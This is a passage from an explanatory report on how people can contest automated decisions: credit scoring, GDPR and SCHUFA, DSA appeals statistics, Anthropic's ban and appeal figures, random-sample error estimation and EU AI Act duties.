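where *Y* = 1 means that the person repays and *τ* is the bank's threshold, here 0.9. The bank doesn't know this probability. It uses a model's estimate, calculated from the data on file, so it can go wrong because the estimate is bad or because the file is.

A bank can apply its rule correctly to an applicant's data and still refuse a person who would repay the loan. If 85 of every 100 people with Lena's data would repay, and the bank's rule is to refuse all 100, it refuses 85 people who would have repaid.

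These definitions take the bank's principles as given. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside ethical objections, such as that a 90% threshold is too strict or that the model discriminates. They do so because most disputes never reach a court, and an applicant negotiating with a bank is in a stronger position if she can show that it has broken its own rules.

### Why an explanation does not prove a mistake

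Many researchers have assumed that explanations help people contest decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2017 that counterfactual explanations do this. A year later, Selbst and Barocas argued that an explanation that conflicts with common sense can expose a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues produced such a conflict with a model trained on German credit records. The model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Nobody would expect a bank to prefer the larger loan. Yet they argue that even this does not prove the refusal wrong:

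1. To get the refusal reversed, the applicant has to show that the model's decision was wrong for exactly her data.
2. An explanation describes how the model's output changes with its inputs. It contains no information about who would repay.
3. To find a mistake, she therefore has to add a rule of thumb, such as that almost identical applicants should receive the same decision.
4. Even if the rule is correct, a conflict with it shows only that the model is wrong about her or about someone similar. Perhaps the bank should have refused both.
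5. Most models are wrong about somebody similar, so this is too little to justify a reversal.

The fourth step is the most important, and a made-up model illustrates it. Let *x* be an applicant's true chance of repaying, and let the bank approve anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%. The model's estimate is 2*x* if *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. Another with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and is approved. Although the model treats these two very similar applicants differently, the first was correctly refused. The bank should have refused the second too, because both have a true chance below 50%.

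LIME, which estimates how small changes in each feature affect the score, proves even less. In the same model, an applicant with a true chance of 60% gets an estimate of 80%, and the estimate falls as the true chance rises. LIME would reveal this pattern, but the pattern shows only that the estimates are inaccurate, because the bank is right to approve this applicant and everyone whose true chance is within ten percentage points of hers.

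The argument is less convincing for *Anchors*, a method that looks for a few facts that almost guarantee the model's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an anchor for refusal that conflicts with a correct rule under which certain other facts are enough for approval. In their counterexample, the person does not meet the rule's conditions. If she did, the rule alone would prove that the refusal was wrong given her data, and she would not need the explanation.

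The bank in the German example would also struggle to defend refusing a loan of 1,344 marks when its model would approve one of 1,382. If a smaller loan is no riskier, the two decisions can't both be right. A real bank's model may produce fewer such inconsistencies, because the researchers let this one fit its training data too closely. It was correct for 68% of applicants, whereas approving everyone would have been correct for 70%.

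### Evidence for a review and evidence for a reversal

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. They call a decision contestable if the applicant can show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. The German applicant could probably do this. The distinction removes part of the conflict with the older view, because the argument that explanations prove too little is about overturning decisions.

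Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most useful against discrimination. If a job applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she doesn't need to show that she would have done the job well, because the employer may not use race at all. In other cases, a counterfactual is not enough. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his condition had lowered the result and did not affect his work.

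Discrimination can also depend on a combination of features. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten such yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data, as Ana's case shows. Lena could notice the wrong figure only because her letter happened to mention her credit use. Huang and Grote describe a similar mortgage applicant and conclude that lenders should simply ask people to check the data on file.

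### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by the company's own standards, can justify a reversal: wrong data, disagreement between equally good models, and relevant facts the model did not use.

An applicant has the clearest case when the data are wrong. Lena can prove her limit with a statement from the card company, and her corrected score of 460 is above the pass mark. But the correction has to change the result. If her true usage were 60% of her limit, she would score 440 and the refusal would stand. The argument also assumes that the model is right about the corrected data, which the bank can hardly deny while it uses the model for everyone else. Other typical errors are an outdated job, a debt listed twice, or a court record that belongs to someone with the same name, like the eviction on Ana's file.

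The second kind, *predictive multiplicity*, arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. If a bank repeats the training, it gets a different model of about the same accuracy. Suppose it trains 100 models in this way, and 60 refuse Lena while 40 approve her. Whichever decision is correct given her data, at least 40 of the models are wrong. If the bank has no reason to prefer the model it used, it had at least a 40% chance of choosing one that was wrong about her. In general,

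chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the two shares.

This is a good reason to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal. The smaller share cannot exceed 50%, so this formula alone cannot show that a refusal was probably wrong. Agreement among the models would not prove the refusal right either, because all 100 learned from the same records and may share the same bias.

The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model does not take into account. Lena may have a short credit history because the bank counts only domestic credit and she lived for ten years in Canada, where she repaid a car loan. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student could submit earlier drafts. In a medical example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets often contain too little iron. But this patient has thalassaemia,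 a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him.

Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such facts with a proof that a perfect predictor makes no more mistakes, on average, when it has more information. This holds if the bank approves everyone with a better than even chance of repaying, but it can fail at a stricter threshold. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 92% chance and the bank requires 90%. It approves all of them, and 8 default. The bank then learns a new fact about each applicant, which puts half of them at 96% and half at 88%. It refuses the second half, including 44 people who would have repaid, and 2 of the 50 it approves default. That makes 46 mistakes instead of 8, although the bank may still prefer this result because a default costs it more than a lost customer.

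The proof also assumes that the bank learns the new fact about everyone, whereas applicants will submit only what helps them. The bank rarely has a model that includes the fact, so someone has to judge how much Lena's Canadian loan matters. No evidence could correct some mistakes, such as refusing an applicant who seems certain to default but would repay only because she later wins the lottery.

### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

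Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail. The table applies them to Lena.

| What is missing | What happens to Lena | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A reason | The bank refuses her without saying why | A duty to explain |
| Evidence | The letter mentions credit use, but she cannot check or test the figure | Access to data and the right to query the model |
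| A forum | She can prove the mistake, but the bank accepts no appeals | A duty to offer an appeal |
| Standards | Staff hear her appeal but can decide it however they like | Published criteria |
| A remedy | The bank admits the mistake but changes nothing | A duty to correct it |

Existing rules mostly address decisions made without giving reasons. To see whether evidence affects the success of a challenge, Stewart collected 168 mostly American legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions in areas such as jobs, credit, housing, welfare and criminal justice. Stewart counted a case as successful if it ended in a court win, an official finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

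| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Undecided | Success rate in decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Claimants with at least some access won 101 of 109 decided cases, and those without won 1 of 11. The one win without access came when California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits because of public outcry, not because anyone had proved the system wrong. All six cases lost despite full access were against online platforms, which American law shields from many claims.

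The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among claimants with access, the success rate was 94% whether they received a detailed explanation or none. All four claimants who received detailed explanations but had no access lost.

These figures do not show that access causes people to win, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. Claimants who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may give up before a decision. Companies often settle when the evidence is damaging, and judges may be readier to order disclosure in a strong case. All of this would produce a high success rate even if access had little effect. The comparison group is also small, because 17 of the 28 cases without access were still undecided.

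Stewart's definition of access may have widened the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims were general. Claimants who argued their cases well were therefore more likely to be counted as having access.

Stewart also classified all the cases alone. When Stewart reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, the results matched on access for 47 and on outcome for 48. That shows consistency, but another person might have classified them differently. The study is better evidence of where challenges get stuck than of how many more would succeed if everyone had access.

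### A right to test the model

Freiesleben and colleagues, Huang and Grote, and Stewart all propose letting people run the model with changed inputs. Lena could enter 50% credit use and see the score rise to 460. She would still have to prove that 50% was the true figure, but she would know the proof was worth getting. She could also choose what to test, which a counterfactual explanation doesn't allow.

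Stewart gives the most detailed plan. After an unfavourable decision, a person has 30 days to request access to the model and can make up to 50 queries. The company has to use the version of the model that made the decision, and it returns scores without revealing how the model works. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This does not reverse the decision automatically, but it gives her grounds for an appeal in which the employer has to justify the difference.

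Applicants may not know what to test. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows all about her own life but not which part of it is relevant. They suggest help from case workers who know the model and earlier disputes. Stewart proposes running standard tests automatically, which would use 10 to 15 of the 50 queries.

One objection is that applicants could learn to game the model. Lena could ask for a higher card limit shortly before applying, which would lower her credit use without making her more likely to repay. Huang and Grote warn that better-off people can do this more easily, which could increase inequality. Stewart expects the limit of 50 queries to prevent anyone from mapping a model. That may be true of a model with hundreds of interacting features, but Lena's bank uses a simple formula with three, so her own score and three well-chosen queries would reveal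 every weight. Applicants could also pool their results.

Companies could also cheat by answering test queries with a fairer model, the same trick that can fool SHAP and LIME. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections, logs and penalties.

Trade secrets are easier to protect if applicants can query the model and see only its outputs than if the formula must be published. But with enough queries, an outsider can reconstruct the model or learn private facts about people in its training data. Limiting queries reduces these risks, but also makes applicants less likely to find a mistake.

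Nobody knows what such a system would cost. Stewart estimates that it would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying the model, partly because only about 4% of American consumers with active credit dispute their credit data each year. But most consumers with active credit have not recently been refused a loan, and people who have would probably use the right more often. Training several equally good models and reading applicants' additional evidence would also add to the cost. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company cannot afford to let people contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them.

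### What European law gives an applicant

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

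The GDPR lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a fully automated decision, so Lena would have these rights if no human took part. But many lenders buy a score from a credit agency and make the final decision themselves. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved.

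A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to share her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. She complained to the data protection authority in 2018 and went to court after it rejected her complaint in 2020.

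The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Any other reading would have left a gap, because the bank that makes the decision usually doesn't have the information, and the agency that has it could say it made no decision.

The ruling did not give OQ a loan. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had been decisive in her case, whether an exception allowed it, and whether SCHUFA met the other requirements. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased the disputed score.

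Article 22 also does not specify what evidence must lead to a reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law already entitles people to see their data, test the model and learn whether equally good models give different results. But Stewart writes that in practice Article 22 produces only explanations, and that the SCHUFA ruling did not address testing. Lena's strongest rights concern her data, which the GDPR lets her see and have corrected.

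The EU is now revising these rules through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission's proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An April compromise text, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition. It also clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make that exception easier to use. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

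### Correcting credit data in the United States

American law has a more concrete procedure for correcting wrong data. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute any mistake. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete information that is wrong or that it cannot verify. Stewart puts the number of disputes at about 8 million a year.

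This would probably get Lena's card limit corrected, but the law does not require the lender to reconsider its refusal, so she would have to apply again. She also has no right to find out beforehand whether the correction would change the result.

### Do human reviewers correct the model?

A right to human review helps only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the model. If the reviewer at Lena's bank recalculates the score from the same file, with the same 70%, the result will again be 420.

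In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked people online to predict outcomes in loan and pretrial release cases with the help of a risk score. The participants judged the score's accuracy poorly and did not rely on it less when it performed worse. They were not professional loan officers, who might do better.

Experienced staff did better in a real service. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had information about the family besides the score.

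Human involvement can also make a decision harder to contest, because a bank may say that its loan officer reached the same conclusion independently of the score. Huang and Grote point out that the applicant then needs to know how the officer used the model's advice, but they leave that problem for later work. Stewart argues that the bank should still have to explain a score that changes for no good reason. If the score influenced the officer, the fault matters, and if it did not, the bank should say why it uses the model.

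A bank can check its reviewers by occasionally giving them invented appeals that contain a known mistake, such as an outdated card limit, and counting how many they correct. It should also include appeals against correct refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every decision would get a perfect score.

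## Removed posts and banned accounts: reasons, appeals and outside review

Online platforms remove posts and suspend accounts by the million, often using software alone. Users appealed against 165 million platform decisions in the two years after the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

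### Three steps under the Digital Services Act

Suppose Jonas offers a set of kitchen knives on a social network, and the network's software removes the post as a weapons sale. (Jonas is invented.) Under Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the network has to send him a *statement of reasons*, which must cover:

- what the network did to the post and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
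- the facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone had reported the post
- whether software found the post or helped to make the decision
- which law or which of the network's own rules the post broke, and why
- how Jonas can challenge the decision

The network owes the same statement to people whose accounts it suspends or whose posts it shows to fewer users.

Jonas then has at least six months to complain to the network, free of charge. If his complaint shows that the post broke no law or rule, the network must restore it without undue delay. Software alone may remove a post, but under Article 20 it may not decide a complaint alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the network leaves it up.

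If Jonas loses, he can turn to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This costs him little or nothing, and the network pays the body's fees if he wins. The network must cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision. Jonas can also go to court at any stage.

In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. Most disputes are therefore about whether a platform applied its rules correctly, and much less about whether those rules are fair.

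### How informative the statements are

Platforms also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses the 630 million statements that eight large social networks submitted in the second half of 2025 and compares them with the totals in the networks' own transparency reports.

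Earlier studies reviewed by Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms mostly cited a breach of their terms without naming the provision. Jonas would learn from such a statement that he was accused of breaking a rule, but not that the software had mistaken his bread knife for a weapon, so he would not know what to dispute.

The information about automation is unreliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but labelled none of their statements as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its roughly 220,000 statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had acted on the content the same day it appeared.

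Many statements are also missing from the database. X reported almost 21 million actions under its own terms but submitted no statements about them. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on users' content and submitted 170,000 statements.

The messages that users received may have been more complete than the copies in the database. But outsiders cannot read those messages in bulk, and the database was supposed to let them check how platforms make decisions. Trujillo and colleagues recommend requiring platforms to fill in more of the fields about a decision's grounds and defining what counts as automated.

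### Complaints to the platforms

Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a Danish government centre, used the platforms' official reports to calculate how they handled complaints from EU users in the second half of 2025 (*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, 2026).

| Platform | Complaints per month | Complaints per million users | Fully or partly reversed | Median handling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
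| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 14,093 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 4,895 | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 4,122 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| X | 105,156 | 1,624 | 6% | 104 hours |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 139 | 27% | 4 hours |
| Pinterest | 55,237 | 653 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 446 | 69% | 7 hours |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 219 | 12% | 11 hours |

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* used the same official data and found nearly the same rates for TikTok and Snapchat. For YouTube, however, it reported 7 million complaints in the half-year and a reversal rate of 9.6%, compared with the centre's 400,000 and 27%. Maynard probably included complaints about advertisements.

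X's 6% is misleading in another way, because three out of four complaints to X never reached a decision. Of those that did, about a quarter succeeded.

LinkedIn's 69% doesn't prove that it is the least accurate either. Most of its moderation targets suspected fake accounts, and it may restore many of them once the owners prove who they are. Online shops have even higher rates. Maynard reports 93.5% for the clothing retailer SHEIN. A shop may be right to remove a product that lacks a safety certificate, then put it back on sale once the seller sends the certificate in.

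Instagram's median of 12 minutes raises the question of whether a person looks at each complaint. The Danish centre notes that the official reports do not show whether people or algorithms handle them. TikTok receives about 82,000 complaints a day from the EU, so review by people at two minutes each would fill about 340 eight-hour shifts a day. In January 2026, a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it enforces the ban on purely automated complaint decisions (Arimont, 2026, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*).

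A human reviewer also needs new information, as the case of Lena's credit limit showed. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta, which owns both, denied breaking the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Without a way to add an explanation, Jonas could not tell the reviewer that his knives were for cooking, and the reviewer would see only the post that had misled the software.

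People who want a post taken down may have a harder time. Arimont cites a project in which the organisation HateAid reported illegal content to large platforms and complained when they refused to act. Its success rate fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, and cases often remained undecided for more than 90 or 180 days. These were HateAid's own cases, so the rates may not hold for other users. The consultancy KPMG compared independent auditors' reports on large platforms and found that complaint handling was among the duties with the most negative audit opinions.

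### When the outside reviewer receives nothing to review

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the certified dispute bodies. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and checks whether a platform followed its own policies. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit, and took 65 days on average to decide a case.

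Appeals Centre Europe overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193 after reviewing the content, according to its *Transparency Report*. In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of the total, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre made a *default decision* in the user's favour without seeing it.

This happens most often when a platform has suspended an account. The centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms either say they cannot find it or send only the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. Users in the other disputes may have a decision in their favour, but no independent reviewer has examined whether the suspension was right, and Meta does not have to lift it.

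Default decisions also distort the statistics. Maynard reports that outside bodies ruled against very large platforms in 85.5% of disputes in the second half of 2025, and suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage or that platforms may be too lenient when reviewing their own decisions. A simpler explanation is that many of the rulings were default decisions. Users won 88% of their cases at Appeals Centre Europe if default decisions count as wins, but only 59% of the cases in which the centre saw the content.

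The 59% figure also combines very different disputes. The centre overturned 52% of decisions to remove content, 63% of decisions to leave it up and 35% of account suspensions. Jonas would have had a good chance, because the centre overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed under rules on restricted goods and services. But almost half of the cases it reviewed concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Many of these cases came from campaign groups, which may choose clear violations. Platforms also influence the figures because they send the centre content for only some cases, so the 35% rate may not apply to the thousands of account suspensions it could not review.

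Some users get a remedy. A Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre agreed with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026, about three months after the complaint. But the centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech disputes brought by three campaign groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. It does not receive consistent information about what happens after its decisions.

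Meta's outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, takes a small number of cases and makes policy recommendations. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that the board would for the first time examine Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

### Anthropic's account bans

AI companies also ban users. Anthropic detects violations of its rules with classifiers, which are versions of Claude. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

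| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

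Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both increased almost eightfold, while successful appeals increased 25-fold. Anthropic does not give a reason alongside the figures. The classifiers may have made more mistakes, the reviewers may have become more generous, or the new bans may have affected a different kind of user. Some of the successful appeals may also concern bans from the previous half-year.

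Anthropic states that banned users may appeal, but does not describe alongside these figures what reasons a ban notice contains or who reads the appeals. European users cannot always rely on the DSA either. Anthropic writes in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the act.

Anthropic's overturn rate of 10.6% is far below TikTok's 46% and close to Snapchat's 12%. This does not show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes than TikTok, because TikTok's figure mostly concerns posts, and people may appeal for different reasons on each service.

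### Why neither 0.37% nor 10.6% is the error rate

Only 3.5% of the people banned in early 2026 appealed, and 10.6% of those appeals succeeded. The 42,000 successful appeals equal 0.37% of all 11.4 million bans, but this is the error rate only if every ban that nobody appealed was correct. Applying the 10.6% rate to all bans gives about 1.2 million wrong bans, but this assumes that bans without an appeal were wrong just as often as bans with one. Both calculations also assume that the reviewers judged every appeal correctly.

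The true share is

*a* × *e*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *e*₂,

where *a* is the share of bans that people appealed, *e*₁ is the error rate among those bans and *e*₂ is the error rate among the rest. If the reviewers were right, *a* is 3.5% and *e*₁ is 10.6%. The table shows the result for different values of *e*₂.

| Error rate among bans without an appeal | Wrong bans in total | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
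| 0% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 152,000 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 592,000 | 5.2% |
| 10.6% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 20% | 2.2 million | 19.7% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the first column, and the appeal figures contain no information about it. People with a strong case may be more likely to appeal, as with the rejected rental applicants in the first section, which would put the rate below 10.6%. But the rate could also be higher if many wrongly banned people have free accounts and do not bother to appeal.

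The same problem affects the platforms. In a typical month, Pinterest made about 355,000 moderation decisions per million users on its own initiative and received 653 complaints, or roughly one for every 540 decisions. Its 28% reversal rate covers only decisions that users complained about, so it provides very little evidence of whether the rest were correct.

### Reviewing a random sample

To estimate the error rate, a company can choose bans at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and have careful reviewers decide each case again. Suppose Anthropic reviewed 2,000 of its 11.4 million bans and found that 60 were wrong. The estimate would be 3%, with a 95% margin of error of

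1.96 × √[0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 2,000] ≈ 0.0075,

or about 0.75 percentage points. The true number of wrong bans would probably lie between about 257,000 and 428,000. That is a wide range, but far narrower than the one in the table. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of bans, so a company with ten times as many bans would not need a larger sample.

A company can learn more by sampling different kinds of bans separately. Suppose 10 million of the bans hit automated spam accounts and 1.4 million hit people whose conversations had triggered a classifier. A simple random sample of 2,000 bans would include only about 250 from the classifier group. If the company instead reviewed 1,000 from each group and found error rates of 0.5% and 12%, it would estimate 50,000 wrong bans in the spam group and 168,000 in the classifier group. The overall error rate would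 be only 1.9%, but the company would know to look for the problem in the classifier group.

Meta measures the precision of its post removals, meaning the share that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check samples of content the company has acted against and label each item as a violation or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes measuring precision separately for each type of violation before adding up the mistakes. Otherwise, the hundreds of millions of spam removals would hide a high error rate in a smaller category, such as incitement to violence.

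Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one removal in ten was a mistake, and reported that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Someone whose post has been removed will care more about the first figure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reported that by the end of June 2026, precision, the share of removals that were correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

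Figures on Instagram's moderation mistakes vary widely. In the second half of 2025, Instagram reversed 40% of the decisions that EU users complained about. Meta's worldwide samples from the third quarter suggest up to 13% of Instagram's removals were wrong. In its EU report, Meta gave its moderation systems a precision of 97%, which would mean 3% of their removals were wrong. These figures are compatible because they cover different regions and kinds of decision, but only the sampled figure was designed to measure how often Instagram removes content by mistake.

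Random review also has weaknesses. Meta's staff judge the company's removals by its own rules, and if they misread a rule or a dialect in a way that matches the software's errors, they will confirm those errors. An outside body could check their work by labeling part of the same sample. An AI company may have to read private conversations to review its bans, though a few thousand would be enough. As in Amsterdam, finding the cases that the software missed would require a separate sample, in this case of accounts still in use. That sample would have to be much larger because serious misuse is rare.

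### Do reversals correct the software?

If Jonas's complaint succeeds, the DSA obliges the network to restore his post, but not to look for other people whose kitchen knives the same software misclassified as weapons. Each of them has to complain separately. The network could help them by searching for similar removals whenever it reverses one.

Some of what reviewers learn reaches the software. The Danish centre notes that human moderators' decisions often help to train moderation systems. Meta uses its estimates of wrongful removals to check whether a change to its software or policies has caused more mistakes. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. When Meta disclosed this, it did not say how many posts the bug had affected or whether it had restored them. Anthropic does not state with its ban figures whether it retrains its classifiers after successful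 appeals.

Retraining on successful appeals alone could make a classifier fairer to people who appeal without making it fairer to anyone else. Suppose a classifier wrongly bans 1,000 players of fantasy games and 1,000 people who write in Hungarian. If 10% of the players and 1% of the Hungarian speakers appeal, and every appeal succeeds, the company gets 100 corrected examples about games and 10 in Hungarian, and would conclude that games were the main problem. A random sample of bans would contain about equal numbers of mistakes from the two groups. Anthropic can also find mistakes without any appeals, as it did when it used Clio and found that its classifiers were flagging Dungeons & Dragons players.

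Overturn rates are still useful as a warning. If the share of people who appeal stays the same but appeals suddenly succeed more often, something has probably changed in the software, the rules, the users or the review. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 show this pattern. A company that tracked the overturn rate for each classifier and language could see where the change began and start by reviewing a random sample of the bans there.

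### Abusive appeals

Platforms reasonably worry that people will misuse the appeals system. A spammer can write a program that appeals every ban on thousands of accounts, taking up reviewers' time that honest users need. These appeals can also lower the overturn rate even when the platform has made no fewer mistakes. If 400 of 1,000 honest appeals succeed, the rate is 40%. If a spammer adds 3,000 hopeless ones, it drops to 10%.

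Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing complaints for a reasonable time from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. Platforms must warn them first and judge each case individually, taking into account how many of the person's complaints were unfounded and what the person intended.

Platforms used this power about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard, and YouTube made 1.52 million of these suspensions. Platforms suspended only 438 people for repeatedly sending unfounded reports about other people's content.

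By Maynard's count, YouTube issued about one suspension for every five complaints it handled, a figure that is hard to interpret. Unless YouTube leaves the suspended users' complaints out of its total, either these users sent a large share of all complaints or YouTube suspends people after very few. Most of the suspended users may well be spammers, but an honest user can also send several hopeless complaints if nobody has explained which rule she broke. If YouTube then stops reading her complaints, she cannot use them to challenge a removal that is wrong. A platform could check for this by reviewing a random sample of the complaints it refused to process.

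## The EU AI Act: duties to monitor, report and explain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes duties to monitor a model after release, report serious failures and explain individual decisions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The regulation comes from the same package as changes to the GDPR that are still only proposed.

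### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the act. Or its purpose may fall into one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit and public benefits.

A model that scores loan applicants is on the list, and one like Amsterdam's Smart Check probably is too. Ana's tenant-screening model would count only if predicting rent arrears is a form of credit scoring, because housing is not a separate area on the list. A program with a narrow task, such as converting CVs to a standard format, can be exempt from the high-risk label unless it profiles people. The European Commission published draft guidelines on these distinctions in May 2026, and the final version is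 due in August 2027.

### A hiring system and its duties

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applications. A supermarket chain uses it to fill a manager's post, and interviews the top 50 of 300 applicants. Marta worked part-time for six years while her children were small. The program mistakes those years for unemployment and ranks her 212th. (Marta, the chain and the program are invented.)

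Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the program is high-risk. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The table shows the duties each will have once the high-risk rules take effect.

| Article | Who must act | Who sees the result | What Marta receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72: monitoring | Software company | The authorities, if they ask | Nothing |
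| 26: oversight in use | Supermarket chain | Software company, and the authority if there is a risk | A notice that the chain uses the system |
| 73: serious incidents | Software company, or the chain if it can't reach the company | National authority, which informs the Commission | Nothing |
| 85: complaints | Marta, or anyone else | National authority | No guaranteed remedy |
| 86: explanation | Supermarket chain | Marta | An explanation, if she asks |

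### What the software company must monitor

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the program's performance "actively and systematically" as long as the program is in use. The data must show whether the program still meets the act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. The company must write a monitoring plan and keep it with its technical documentation. Authorities can inspect this documentation, but applicants have no right to see it.

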